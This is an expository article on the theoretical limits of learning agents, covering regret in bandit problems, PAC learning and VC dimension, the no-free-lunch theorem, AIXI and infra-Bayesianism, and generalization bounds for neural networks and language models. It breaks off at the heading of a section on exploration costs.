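# The limits of learning agents in statistical learning theory, universal artificial intelligence and infra-Bayesianism

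## Learning agents, regret and the three frameworks

A learning agent is a system that acts, observes what follows and adjusts its later actions accordingly. It may be a program that chooses which of two web pages to show, a robot, or an idealized reasoner that exists only in theory. The agent starts out ignorant of its surroundings, and theorists have tried to state exactly how well it can do despite this. Three frameworks address this question: statistical learning theory, Marcus Hutter's universal artificial intelligence, and infra-Bayesianism, a newer framework developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. They share most of their vocabulary but differ in what they assume about the world, so a limit that is severe in one may not arise in another.

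### The interaction

At each step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and higher rewards are better. The history $h$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every history, the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each next action. An environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives, for every history and action, the probability $\mu(o \mid h, a)$ of each next observation. Since both rules take in the whole history, an environment can have a memory. The tutorial *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* has the example of a bird that steps on levers for seed, where a lever may pay out for certain unless the bird used it last, and half the time if it did. Policy and environment together fix the probability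 of any history, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\,\mu(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k).$$

Much of the research on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, makes simplifying assumptions. Leike's doctoral thesis under Hutter, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), drops most of them. The environment may have infinitely many states, the agent may be unable to observe them, and there may be traps it cannot escape.

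With a finite horizon, the interaction stops after $T$ steps and the agent's score is the sum of its rewards. If the interaction never ends, that sum can grow without bound, so theorists usually weight the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards 459 or more steps ahead together carry just under one per cent of the remaining weight. Letting $\gamma$ approach 1 lengthens the agent's effective horizon, as letting $T$ grow does in the finite case.

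### Regret, and two slot machines

Regret is the price of ignorance. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ over $T$ steps it is

$$R_T(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The first term, the benchmark, is the expected reward of the best policy for an agent that knew $\mu$ from the start. The second is the agent's own expected reward. Other benchmarks are possible, so readers need to know which one was used to interpret a regret figure.

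An agent plays one of two slot machines in each of 100 rounds. Machine A pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing; machine B pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Theorists call this kind of problem a bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", and call its actions arms. The agent does not know which machine is which. It plays each machine ten times, then plays the one with more wins for the remaining 80 rounds, tossing a coin if they are tied. Someone who knew which machine was which would play A in every round and expect to win 70.

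Each round on B adds 0.4 to the expected regret, so the regret is 0.4 times the expected number of rounds on B. The ten trials of B always happen, and they add 10 × 0.4 = 4. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) calculates regret the same way for normally distributed rewards.

The regret has another, smaller term because the trials may favor the worse machine. Each trial of B is a win with probability 0.3, and each trial of A is a loss with the same probability. B comes out ahead exactly when B's wins and A's losses total more than ten across the twenty independent trials, which has probability about 0.017. A tie, with a total of exactly ten, has probability about 0.031, and the coin then sends the agent to B half the time. The chance of committing to the wrong machine is therefore about 0.033. That mistake increases the expected loss by 80 × 0.4 = 32,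 so its possibility adds about 1.04 to the regret, for a total of about 5.04.

More trials make the agent less likely to commit to the wrong machine but increase the regret from exploring. With twenty trials of each machine, exploration adds 8 to the expected regret, and the chance of a wrong commitment adds only about 0.1. An agent that skipped the trials and chose by coin toss would have an expected regret of 20.

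Over long runs, how fast regret grows matters more than its size. If regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average per round goes to zero. For example, a regret of 10 over 100 rounds is 0.1 per round, and a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds is 0.01. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the agent's ignorance keeps causing losses at the same average rate.

### Hypotheses, priors and learnability

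Ten wins on a machine are evidence about the eleventh round only for an agent that already takes some environments seriously and ignores others. The set of environments it considers is its hypothesis class, $H$. A Bayesian agent also has a prior, a weight $w(\nu)$ for each $\nu$ in $H$, with the weights summing to 1. Averaging the hypotheses by these weights gives the Bayesian mixture,

$$\xi(o_1 \ldots o_t \mid a_1 \ldots a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in H} w(\nu)\,\nu(o_1 \ldots o_t \mid a_1 \ldots a_t),$$

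which is itself an environment, the one the agent in effect expects to face. Suppose the agent knows that one machine pays with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and gives even weight to the two arrangements. The mixture then puts a win on A at 0.5. After one such win Bayes' rule raises the weight of "A is the good machine" to 0.7, and the mixture puts the next win on A at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A loss on A would bring the weight back to one half.

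A Bayes-optimal policy is one that maximizes expected reward in the mixture:

$$\pi^*_\xi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

It is also the policy with the smallest Bayesian regret, $\sum_\nu w(\nu) R_T(\pi,\nu)$, the prior-weighted average of its regret over the hypotheses. This policy is easy to find because the two payout rates are known. A loss on B is as informative as a win on A, so the agent gains nothing by testing the less promising machine and always plays the more promising one. The balance of evidence then moves as a random walk, one step towards the truth with probability 0.7 and one step away with probability 0.3. In a game of any length, the agent spends on average at most 2.5 rounds with the evidence evenly balanced, playing the wrong machine in half of them, and at most 1.875 rounds with the evidence pointing the wrong way. It therefore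 plays the wrong machine at most 3.125 times on average, and its regret never exceeds 3.125 × 0.4 = 1.25.

A hypothesis class is learnable if there are policies $\pi_T$, one for each horizon, such that

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{R_T(\pi_T,\nu)}{T} = 0 \quad \text{for every } \nu \in H.$$

The same family of policies has to work in every member of the class. Such a family exists for any countable class of bandits with finitely many arms. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a short proof, in which the agent plays the arm with the best average reward so far and tries the others at a frequency that falls towards zero.

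Hutter gives an example that does not meet this condition, and Leike repeats it. In one environment, going left on the first step brings reward 1 forever and going right brings reward 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ has average regret $1-p$ in the first environment and $p$ in the second, so no choice of $p$ makes both small.

If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member positive weight, the Bayes-optimal policies learn it. Any family of policies that learns the class has Bayesian regret that tends to zero, and the Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policies is at least as low. Regret is never negative, so the regret in any one environment $\nu$ is at most the Bayesian regret divided by the prior weight $w(\nu)$, and it also tends to zero. But if the true environment has a prior weight of one in a million,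 the agent's regret there can be a million times its Bayesian regret.

These guarantees cover only the environments in $H$. A learning problem is realizable when the true environment $\mu$ is a member of $H$. For an example that is not realizable, suppose that the machines pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 while the agent still assumes 0.7 and 0.3. The agent takes six wins in ten on the worse machine as evidence that it has found the 0.7 machine. With probability 8/35, or about 23 per cent, it ends up on the worse machine for good, which adds 0.2 to its expected regret each round. Its overall expected regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$, even though its hypothesis class is learnable and its prior is even.

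Realizability is a weaker assumption when the class of environments is larger. Leike calls it weak if the class contains all computable environments. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) say such assumptions are often unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's own. Both can be right, since only Appel and Kosoy take limits on the agent's computation into account.

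### The three frameworks

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began statistical learning theory in Moscow in the 1960s, and Leslie Valiant brought running time into it in 1984. In the basic setting, a learner receives labelled examples, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and must predict the labels of new ones. The theorems give the number of examples that suffice for a given accuracy, which depends on the richness of the hypothesis class. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of yes-no functions can label in every possible way. Agnostic learning assumes nothing about the truth, which may lie outside the class, and compares the learner with the best member of a fixed class of predictors or policies. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) reports that agnostic prediction is in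 many natural cases computationally intractable where the realizable version, which assumes the truth lies in the class, is easy. It also reports that agnostic reinforcement learning usually needs an unmanageable amount of data. The basic setting also leaves out action, since a wrong prediction does not change the next example. Work on bandits and reinforcement learning includes action, but usually assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

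Hutter introduced universal artificial intelligence in 2000, building on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of sequence prediction. The hypothesis class contains every computable environment, and a universal prior gives more weight to those with shorter programs. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for that prior. The theory assumes only that the world is computable, and it ignores the computing resources the agent needs. No program can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly, so the hypothesis class excludes any world that contains another AIXI.

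Appel and Kosoy published the first posts on infra-Bayesianism in 2020. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Kosoy described it as a mathematical framework for dealing with non-realizability in the theory of reinforcement learning. Its hypotheses describe the environment only partially. In the simplest version, each action gets a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the agent values the action by the worst distribution in the set. For example, under one hypothesis machine A pays 1 with a probability somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, and machine B with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Machine A then guarantees an expected 0.5 a round, so the benchmark for regret over 100 rounds is 50. If the true probabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, an agent that always plays A has no expected regret by this benchmark, but an expected regret of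 10 against the best policy for the true environment.

Infra-Bayesianism thus still assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true, but that hypothesis can be an incomplete description of the environment. It has no account of traps, and most of its theorems ignore the computation required. It has also had little practical use so far. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation, for decision problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

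### Kinds of limit

Lack of data is the easiest obstacle for an agent to overcome. After ten trials, the agent has a 3 per cent chance of settling on the wrong machine, and more trials can make that chance as small as desired. More data cannot undo an irreversible error, because an agent that has gone left, where the reward is permanently zero, can learn that it chose wrongly but cannot use that knowledge.

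A Bayes-optimal agent can do badly even when its prior gives the true environment positive weight. Leike describes a "dogmatic" prior over the computable environments that makes the agent keep following a bad policy for as long as that policy yields some reward. This is consistent with the theorem that Bayes-optimal policies learn every countable learnable class, because the class of all computable environments includes the left-right pair and so is not learnable. When the true environment is outside the hypothesis class, an agent can do badly even without a trap, as the example of the machines that pay 0.8 and 0.6 shows.

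An agent can have enough data to learn but too little computing power to do so. In the robust bandit problem, which comes from Kosoy and Appel's framework, each hypothesis gives only a set of possible outcome distributions for each arm, and an adversary picks from the set. For one linear version, Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so these have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

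Theorems about limits also differ in how many agents they cover. A lower bound holds for every algorithm. For the same linear problem, Kosoy and Pathak prove that any learner's worst-case regret over the class is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. They show that the class contains ordinary linear bandits, for which the bound had already been proved. Such a bound can be avoided only by changing the problem, for example by using a narrower class, richer feedback or another benchmark. The Bayesian agent whose regret stays below 1.25 does not contradict the bound, since its class has just two members.

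A failure theorem may apply to only one agent. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, meaning that in some computable environments its value does not converge to the optimal value. AIXI fails because of how it explores, and other agents can succeed. Leike proved that Thompson sampling converges in mean to the optimal value in any countable class of environments. In this method, the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again.

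Thompson sampling does not solve the problem of the left-right pair, however. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position, and after the wrong first step every policy earns zero. To prove from convergence that regret grows more slowly than $T$, Leike must also assume that the environment allows recovery from mistakes and that the discounting meets some mild conditions.

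## How many examples learning needs

Lack of data is the limit on learning agents that theorists can measure most exactly. They usually measure it in the basic setting of statistical learning theory, where the learner does not act, so it doesn't need to explore and can't fall into a trap. The learner receives $m$ examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and its label $f(x)$, which is 0 or 1. The inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution $D$, and the learner knows neither $D$ nor the target function $f$. It outputs a predictor $h$, whose error $L_D(h)$ is the probability that $h$ gives the wrong label to a new input from $D$.

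### Probably approximately correct learning

A predictor can fit every example it has seen and still do no better than guessing on new ones. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a learner that must predict from color and softness whether a papaya is tasty. Suppose it memorizes the papayas it has tasted and answers "not tasty" for all others. It makes no mistakes on its examples, but if half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, its true error is one half. The usual remedy is to fix a hypothesis class $H$ in advance and use empirical risk minimization, which outputs a member of $H$ that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples.

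The learner can still fail if its examples are unrepresentative. On an island where 70 per cent of papayas are tasty, a visitor may happen to taste only bad ones. A guarantee can therefore hold only with high probability and up to a small error. The class $H$ is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if there are an algorithm and a function $m_H$ with the following property. For every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, every distribution $D$ and every target in $H$, if the algorithm receives at least $m_H(\varepsilon,\delta)$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it outputs a predictor with error at most $\varepsilon$. The number $m_H(\varepsilon,\delta)$ does not depend on $D$ or on the target, so the learner can work out beforehand how many examples to collect.

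For a finite class, a short argument gives such a number. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds $\varepsilon$. A bad hypothesis labels one random example correctly with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all $m$ examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Because the target is in $H$, empirical risk minimization always finds a hypothesis that fits all the examples, and it fails only if that hypothesis is bad. The probability of failure is at most $\delta$ when

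$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a class of $2^{20}$ hypotheses, about a million, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\ln|H|$ is 13.86 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 4.61. Their sum divided by 0.05 is 369.4, so 370 examples suffice. Doubling the class adds only 14 examples, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the class's size. A finite class can still be far too large to learn in practice. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most $10^9$ bits can implement, for which the same formula gives about 14 billion examples.

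Agnostic PAC learning drops the assumption that the target is in $H$, and even the assumption that the input determines the label, since two papayas of the same color and softness may taste different. The learner must now come within $\varepsilon$ of the best member of $H$:

$$L_D(h) \le \min_{h' \in H} L_D(h') + \varepsilon.$$

For a finite class, $2\ln(2|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ examples suffice, which is 15,330 with the figures above. The agnostic case needs more examples because even the best hypothesis may make mistakes, so a single mistake doesn't rule a hypothesis out as it does in the realizable case. The learner has to estimate error rates closely enough to compare them, and the random fluctuation in such an estimate shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{m}$. The guarantee is also weaker, since a predictor with an error of 0.45 satisfies it if the best member of $H$ has an error of 0.4. A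 richer class may contain a better predictor, but the learner needs more examples to find it.

### VC dimension

The logarithm of $|H|$ can greatly overstate the number of examples needed. Thresholds on the number line, for example, label every input below some cut-off 1 and the rest 0. This class is infinite, so the formula above gives no finite number. Yet a threshold that fits the examples has an error above $\varepsilon$ only if no example falls in a stretch of probability $\varepsilon$ immediately below the true cut-off, or none falls in one immediately above it. Each of these events has probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, so $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples suffice. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 106 examples.

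The number of examples a learner needs depends on how many ways the class can label a finite set of points. A class "shatters" a set if it can label the points in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold gives 0 to the smaller point and 1 to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals, which give label 1 inside and 0 outside, shatter the pair {1, 2}. They cannot give the labels 1, 0, 1 to three points in order, so their VC dimension is 2.

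In both examples the dimension equals the number of parameters, but this is not a general rule. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be 1 if $\sin(\theta x) > 0$ and 0 otherwise. This class has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. Two points, 3/16 and 5/16, are enough to see why:

| $\theta$ | Label of 3/16 | Label of 5/16 |
|---|---|---|
| $2\pi$ | 1 | 1 |
| $4\pi$ | 1 | 0 |
| $8\pi$ | 0 | 1 |
| $16\pi$ | 0 | 0 |

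In binary, the points are 0.0011 and 0.0101. When $\theta = 2^k\pi$, the $k$-th binary digit of each point determines its label, with digit 0 giving label 1 and digit 1 giving label 0. A set of $d$ points can be shattered if their first $2^d$ digits run through every combination across the points, ending with a 1 for every point.

If a class shatters $2m$ points, the labels of $m$ of them carry no information about the others, because whatever labels the others have, some hypothesis fits all $2m$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David put the point philosophically: "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." But if the VC dimension is a finite number $d$, the number of labelings of $m$ points grows only polynomially in $m$, and is at most $(em/d)^d$ once $m$ exceeds $d+1$. Of the 1,024 possible labelings of ten points, thresholds produce 11 and intervals 56. A version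 of the finite-class argument then works with the number of labelings in place of the number of hypotheses.

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which builds on Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work, combines these facts. A class of yes-no functions is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The same condition is necessary and sufficient for agnostic PAC learnability, and empirical risk minimization succeeds in both settings. For a class of dimension $d$, the necessary number of examples satisfies, for some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$,

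$$C_1\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \le m_H \le C_2\frac{d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{(realizable)},$$

$$C_1\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \le m_H \le C_2\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{(agnostic)}.$$

Halving the permitted error thus roughly doubles the number of examples needed in the realizable case and quadruples it in the agnostic case. The factor $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ in the realizable upper bound comes from the analysis of empirical risk minimization. Steve Hanneke removed it in 2016 with an algorithm that combines many predictors trained by empirical risk minimization, so the upper and lower bounds now agree up to a constant factor. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) proves the same rate for an algorithm that trains a predictor on longer and longer initial parts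 of the sample and combines the later versions. This improves the constant by several orders of magnitude.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner can't avoid choosing a hypothesis class by admitting every function. For any learner and any $m$ less than half the number of possible inputs, there are a distribution and a noiseless target on which, with probability at least 1/7, the learner's error after $m$ examples is at least 1/8.

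The proof uses $2m$ equally likely inputs and treats each of the $2^{2m}$ ways of labeling them as a possible target. The learner sees at most $m$ of these inputs, so at least $m$ remain unseen. For any fixed choice of sample inputs and any unseen input $v$, the targets can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at $v$. Both targets in a pair produce the same examples, so the learner makes the same prediction at $v$, which is wrong for exactly one of them. Averaged over all targets, the learner therefore mislabels each unseen input half the time. At least half the inputs are unseen, so its average error is at least 1/4.

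The learner's expected error on some target must be at least the average, so it is 1/4 or more. Let $p$ be the probability that its error on that target is at least 1/8. Since no error exceeds 1, the expected error is at most $p + (1-p)/8$, which reaches 1/4 only if $p$ is at least 1/7. More inputs raise the lower bound on expected error. With 100 times as many inputs as examples, the same argument gives a bound of 0.495, close to the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin.

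The theorem is compatible with the bound for finite classes. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and the learner uses a class of $2^{20}$ targets. The bound implies that 127 examples bring its error to at most 1/8 with probability above 6/7, for every target in the class. The targets on which it fails are among the nearly $2^{1000}$ labelings outside the class.

### What follows for general learners

The theorem shows only that each learner fails on some target. Some readers infer that a general-purpose learner is impossible, but this also requires assuming that all possible targets deserve equal weight and that a learner is a fixed function from data to predictions. Both assumptions can be disputed.

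Equal weighting goes back to David Wolpert, who proved the first theorems of this kind in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate his result with someone who guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing from the previous days. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all histories are equally likely, every rule is expected to be wrong half the time. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, which selects the method that best predicts held-out data, would then be no more justified than selecting the method that predicts it worst.

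Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving all histories equal probability amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned, so the next morning's oatmeal is a fair coin toss whatever happened before. Wolpert's defense was that any other weighting could as easily favor one algorithm as its rival, so users must justify the weighting that favors theirs. He later expressed a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors indexed by all targets, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). This product in effect measures how well the learner's guesses match the targets that occur. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that whoever claims that algorithms are equivalent must justify the equal weights, and that it is unclear what a probability distribution over all learning situations would mean. Their objection defeats the claim of equivalence, but the weaker claim that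 no function from data alone succeeds everywhere still stands.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald challenge the other premise by arguing that most standard algorithms are not functions of the data alone. Empirical risk minimization takes two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class. One can therefore justify it relative to the class by showing that it performs about as well as the class allows, whereas choosing the hypothesis that makes the most mistakes on the data does not. A single algorithm can be general in this sense, because it can take a different class for each problem. But they accept that someone still has to choose the class, that this choice needs a justification, and that demands for justification may go on without end.

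Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make a stronger claim for general learners, based on the kind of data the world produces. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. At most one string in 524,288 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself, so random labels are almost always incompressible. Goldblum and colleagues prove that on sufficiently many random labels no classifier of bounded size does appreciably better than chance. In their experiments on real data, however, trained networks compressed the labels of most of the tables, and of two standard collections of photographs, to well below the length that random labels would require. Networks designed for photographs also generalized well on tables of data, such as airline delays, once the numbers were arranged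 as an image.

If simple targets are common, a learner can admit every hypothesis that a program can express and still prefer the short ones. Write $K(h)$ for the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program for $h$, and $L_S(h)$ for the fraction of examples that $h$ mislabels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such hypothesis satisfies

$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

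With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, a hypothesis with a 1,000-bit program has a true error at most 0.19 above its error on the examples. For a 100,000-bit program, the formula allows a gap of 1.86. This bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out, because no error exceeds 1. The preference for short programs is closely related to the universal prior.

Such a learner is general over compressible problems, which may include most of the problems people care about. The evidence for this is limited because the datasets come from public collections, and people seldom collect labels they expect to be random. Inferring from past datasets that future ones will also be compressible is induction, which David Hume argued nobody can justify without circularity. The theorem therefore allows a learner to be general in practice if the world has enough structure, but mathematics alone cannot establish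 that it does.

### Rates for a fixed distribution

PAC bounds hold for the worst distribution, and which distribution is worst can change with the number of examples $m$. This happens when learning a threshold on the natural numbers. Let $u$ and $v$ be the inputs with positive probability that are nearest to the true cut-off, with $u$ below it and $v$ at or above it. Once both are in the sample, every threshold that fits the examples is correct on every input that can occur. If each has probability 0.1, the chance that either is still missing after 100 examples is about 0.00005. The expected error falls exponentially in $m$ for any fixed distribution. But for every $m$ there is a distribution that gives $u$ probability $1/m$, so the worst-case error falls no faster than in proportion to $1/m$.

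*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies rates that hold for each distribution separately. A class is universally learnable at rate $R$ if one algorithm has, for every realizable distribution, an expected error of at most $C\,R(cm)$ after $m$ examples, where the constants $C$ and $c$ may depend on the distribution. It proves that for every class with at least three members, the best rate is exponential, proportional to $1/m$, or arbitrarily slow. Finite classes have the exponential rate. Thresholds on the real line have the rate $1/m$, because inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the cut-off. The class of all measurable functions on the real line is arbitrarily slow to learn. Some algorithm's error goes to zero for every distribution, but for any proposed rate, there is a distribution on which its error exceeds that rate infinitely often.

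Even a class that is not PAC learnable can have an exponential universal rate. One example uses the natural numbers, divided into consecutive blocks of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on. The class contains every function from the natural numbers to {0, 1} that equals 1 only inside a single block. It shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite. But a learner can predict 0 until it sees an example labeled 1, which identifies the block and leaves finitely many hypotheses. The constants in a universal rate depend on the distribution, which the learner does not know, so a learner that is improving exponentially may still be unable to calculate how many examples it needs.

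### Sequences chosen by an adversary

An adversary who chooses the inputs one by one can make learning much harder. In online learning, the learner sees an input, predicts its label and then sees the true label. The adversary can choose each input based on the learner's earlier predictions, and can wait to see those predictions before settling on a target hypothesis, as long as all the labels remain consistent with some hypothesis in the class.

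A Littlestone tree represents this game. It is a binary tree with an input at each node and two branches, for labels 0 and 1. For every finite path from the root, some hypothesis in the class fits the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the greatest depth of such a tree. An adversary can force $d$ mistakes by moving down a tree of depth $d$ and always giving the label the learner did not predict. If the class has dimension $d$, the learner can make at most $d$ mistakes by always predicting the label whose remaining hypotheses have the larger Littlestone dimension. When the current hypotheses have dimension $k$, the sets that remain after label 0 and after label 1 cannot both have dimension $k$, since joining their trees at the new input would give a tree of depth $k+1$. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

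Thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 have infinite Littlestone dimension. The adversary first asks about 1/2 and contradicts the prediction, which leaves half the interval for the cut-off. It then does the same at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, a deterministic learner has made 20 mistakes, and infinitely many thresholds still fit. Randomizing does not help, because if the adversary chooses each label by coin toss, every learner is wrong in half of the $T$ rounds on average. Some threshold still fits every label, so the learner's expected regret against the best threshold in hindsight is $T/2$. Thresholds are thus PAC learnable from about a hundred examples but not learnable online. For thresholds on a grid of 1,023 points, the Littlestone dimension is 10 and the VC dimension is still 1.

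The same trees determine the universal rates, even though no adversary is present. They explain why thresholds on the natural numbers, which have no infinite Littlestone tree, are easier to learn than thresholds on the real line. A second structure, the VCL tree, has $k$ inputs at each node of level $k$ and a branch for every labeling of them. Hanneke and Moran proved in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (January 2026) that both structures also determine the rates in the agnostic case, where the relevant quantity is how much the learner's error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class.

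| Class | Realizable rate | Agnostic rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | $e^{-m}$ | $e^{-m}$ |
| Infinite, with no infinite Littlestone tree | $e^{-m}$ | $e^{-o(m)}$ |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | $1/m$ | $o(m^{-1/2})$ |
| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

The rate $e^{-o(m)}$ is slower than exponential but can be arbitrarily close to it. The rate $o(m^{-1/2})$ is faster than the uniform agnostic rate of $1/\sqrt{m}$, but no single rate faster than $1/\sqrt{m}$ holds for every distribution. Dropping realizability therefore slows learning much less for some infinite classes than the worst-case theory suggests.

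### Why large neural networks generalize

The VC dimension of the class of functions a neural network can compute grows with the number of weights. With a million 32-bit weights, the class has at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ members, and the finite-class formula gives about 444 million examples for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Yet much larger networks classify new photographs well after training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images.

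In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones and found that standard networks could still fit them, although random labels offer nothing to learn. For yes-no labels, if a class can fit most labelings of $m$ points, the polynomial bound on labelings implies a VC dimension of at least about $m/2$, which makes a VC bound for $m$ examples vacuous. But the same networks generalize when trained on the true labels, so the explanation must involve the data and the particular function that training finds, not the size of the class alone.

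In PAC-Bayes bounds, the learner fixes a prior over the weights before training and outputs a distribution over weights afterwards. The bounds limit the gap between training error and true error according to how far the output distribution has moved from the prior, whatever the number of weights. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a three-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. The bound covers a network whose weights are drawn at random from the output distribution. Later bounds for language models have a similar restriction. A 2024 bound for LLaMA 2, Meta's language model, applies to a version with weights compressed to two bits, and may not hold for the original.

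A good prior matters even when the learner adjusts only a prompt, the text that instructs a language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that when data are scarce, bounds with an uninformative prior can be vacuous because there are so many possible prompts. For example, with 100 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, a uniform prior over 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a bound of 1.05 on the gap between training error and true error. If the prior instead gives the tokens of the chosen prompt a geometric mean probability of one-eighth, the bound falls to 0.48.

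The bounds for language models remain loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bounds on the number of features active in a model instead of the number of weights. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, guessing the next token uniformly at random gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, and the model's measured loss is 7.37 bits. The bound is 14.84 bits with 200,000 calibration samples. With 32,000 samples it is 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss from random guessing. For Google's larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits with 200,000 samples, compared with 17.97 bits for random guessing and a measured loss of 6.43 bits. Being non-vacuous is a modest standard, since the 14.84-bit bound for GPT-2 Small guarantees an average probability for the correct token only about 1.7 times that of a random guess, while the measured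 figure is about 300 times.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the search for such bounds to models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Bounds of this kind apply to new cases from the same distribution as the training data. But an agent's actions partly determine its data, so a predictor that is accurate in the situations one policy produces may be badly wrong in those another policy would reach.

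## What exploration costs

A learner that predicts labels sees the correct label whatever it predicted, but an agent choosing among slot machines sees only the payout of the machine it plays. The agent must therefore sometimes give up reward to learn about the other machines.

Suppose a bandit has $K$ arms, each giving rewards between 0 and 1 from its own fixed distribution, and regret is measured against playing the best arm in all $T$ rounds. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) compares this problem with a version in which the agent also sees the reward every other arm would have given. Both problems are realizable and contain no traps. When the agent sees every arm's reward, worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and the number of arms has at most a logarithmic effect. In the ordinary bandit, it grows like $\sqrt{KT}$, so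 quadrupling the number of arms doubles the regret.

### Small gaps and many arms

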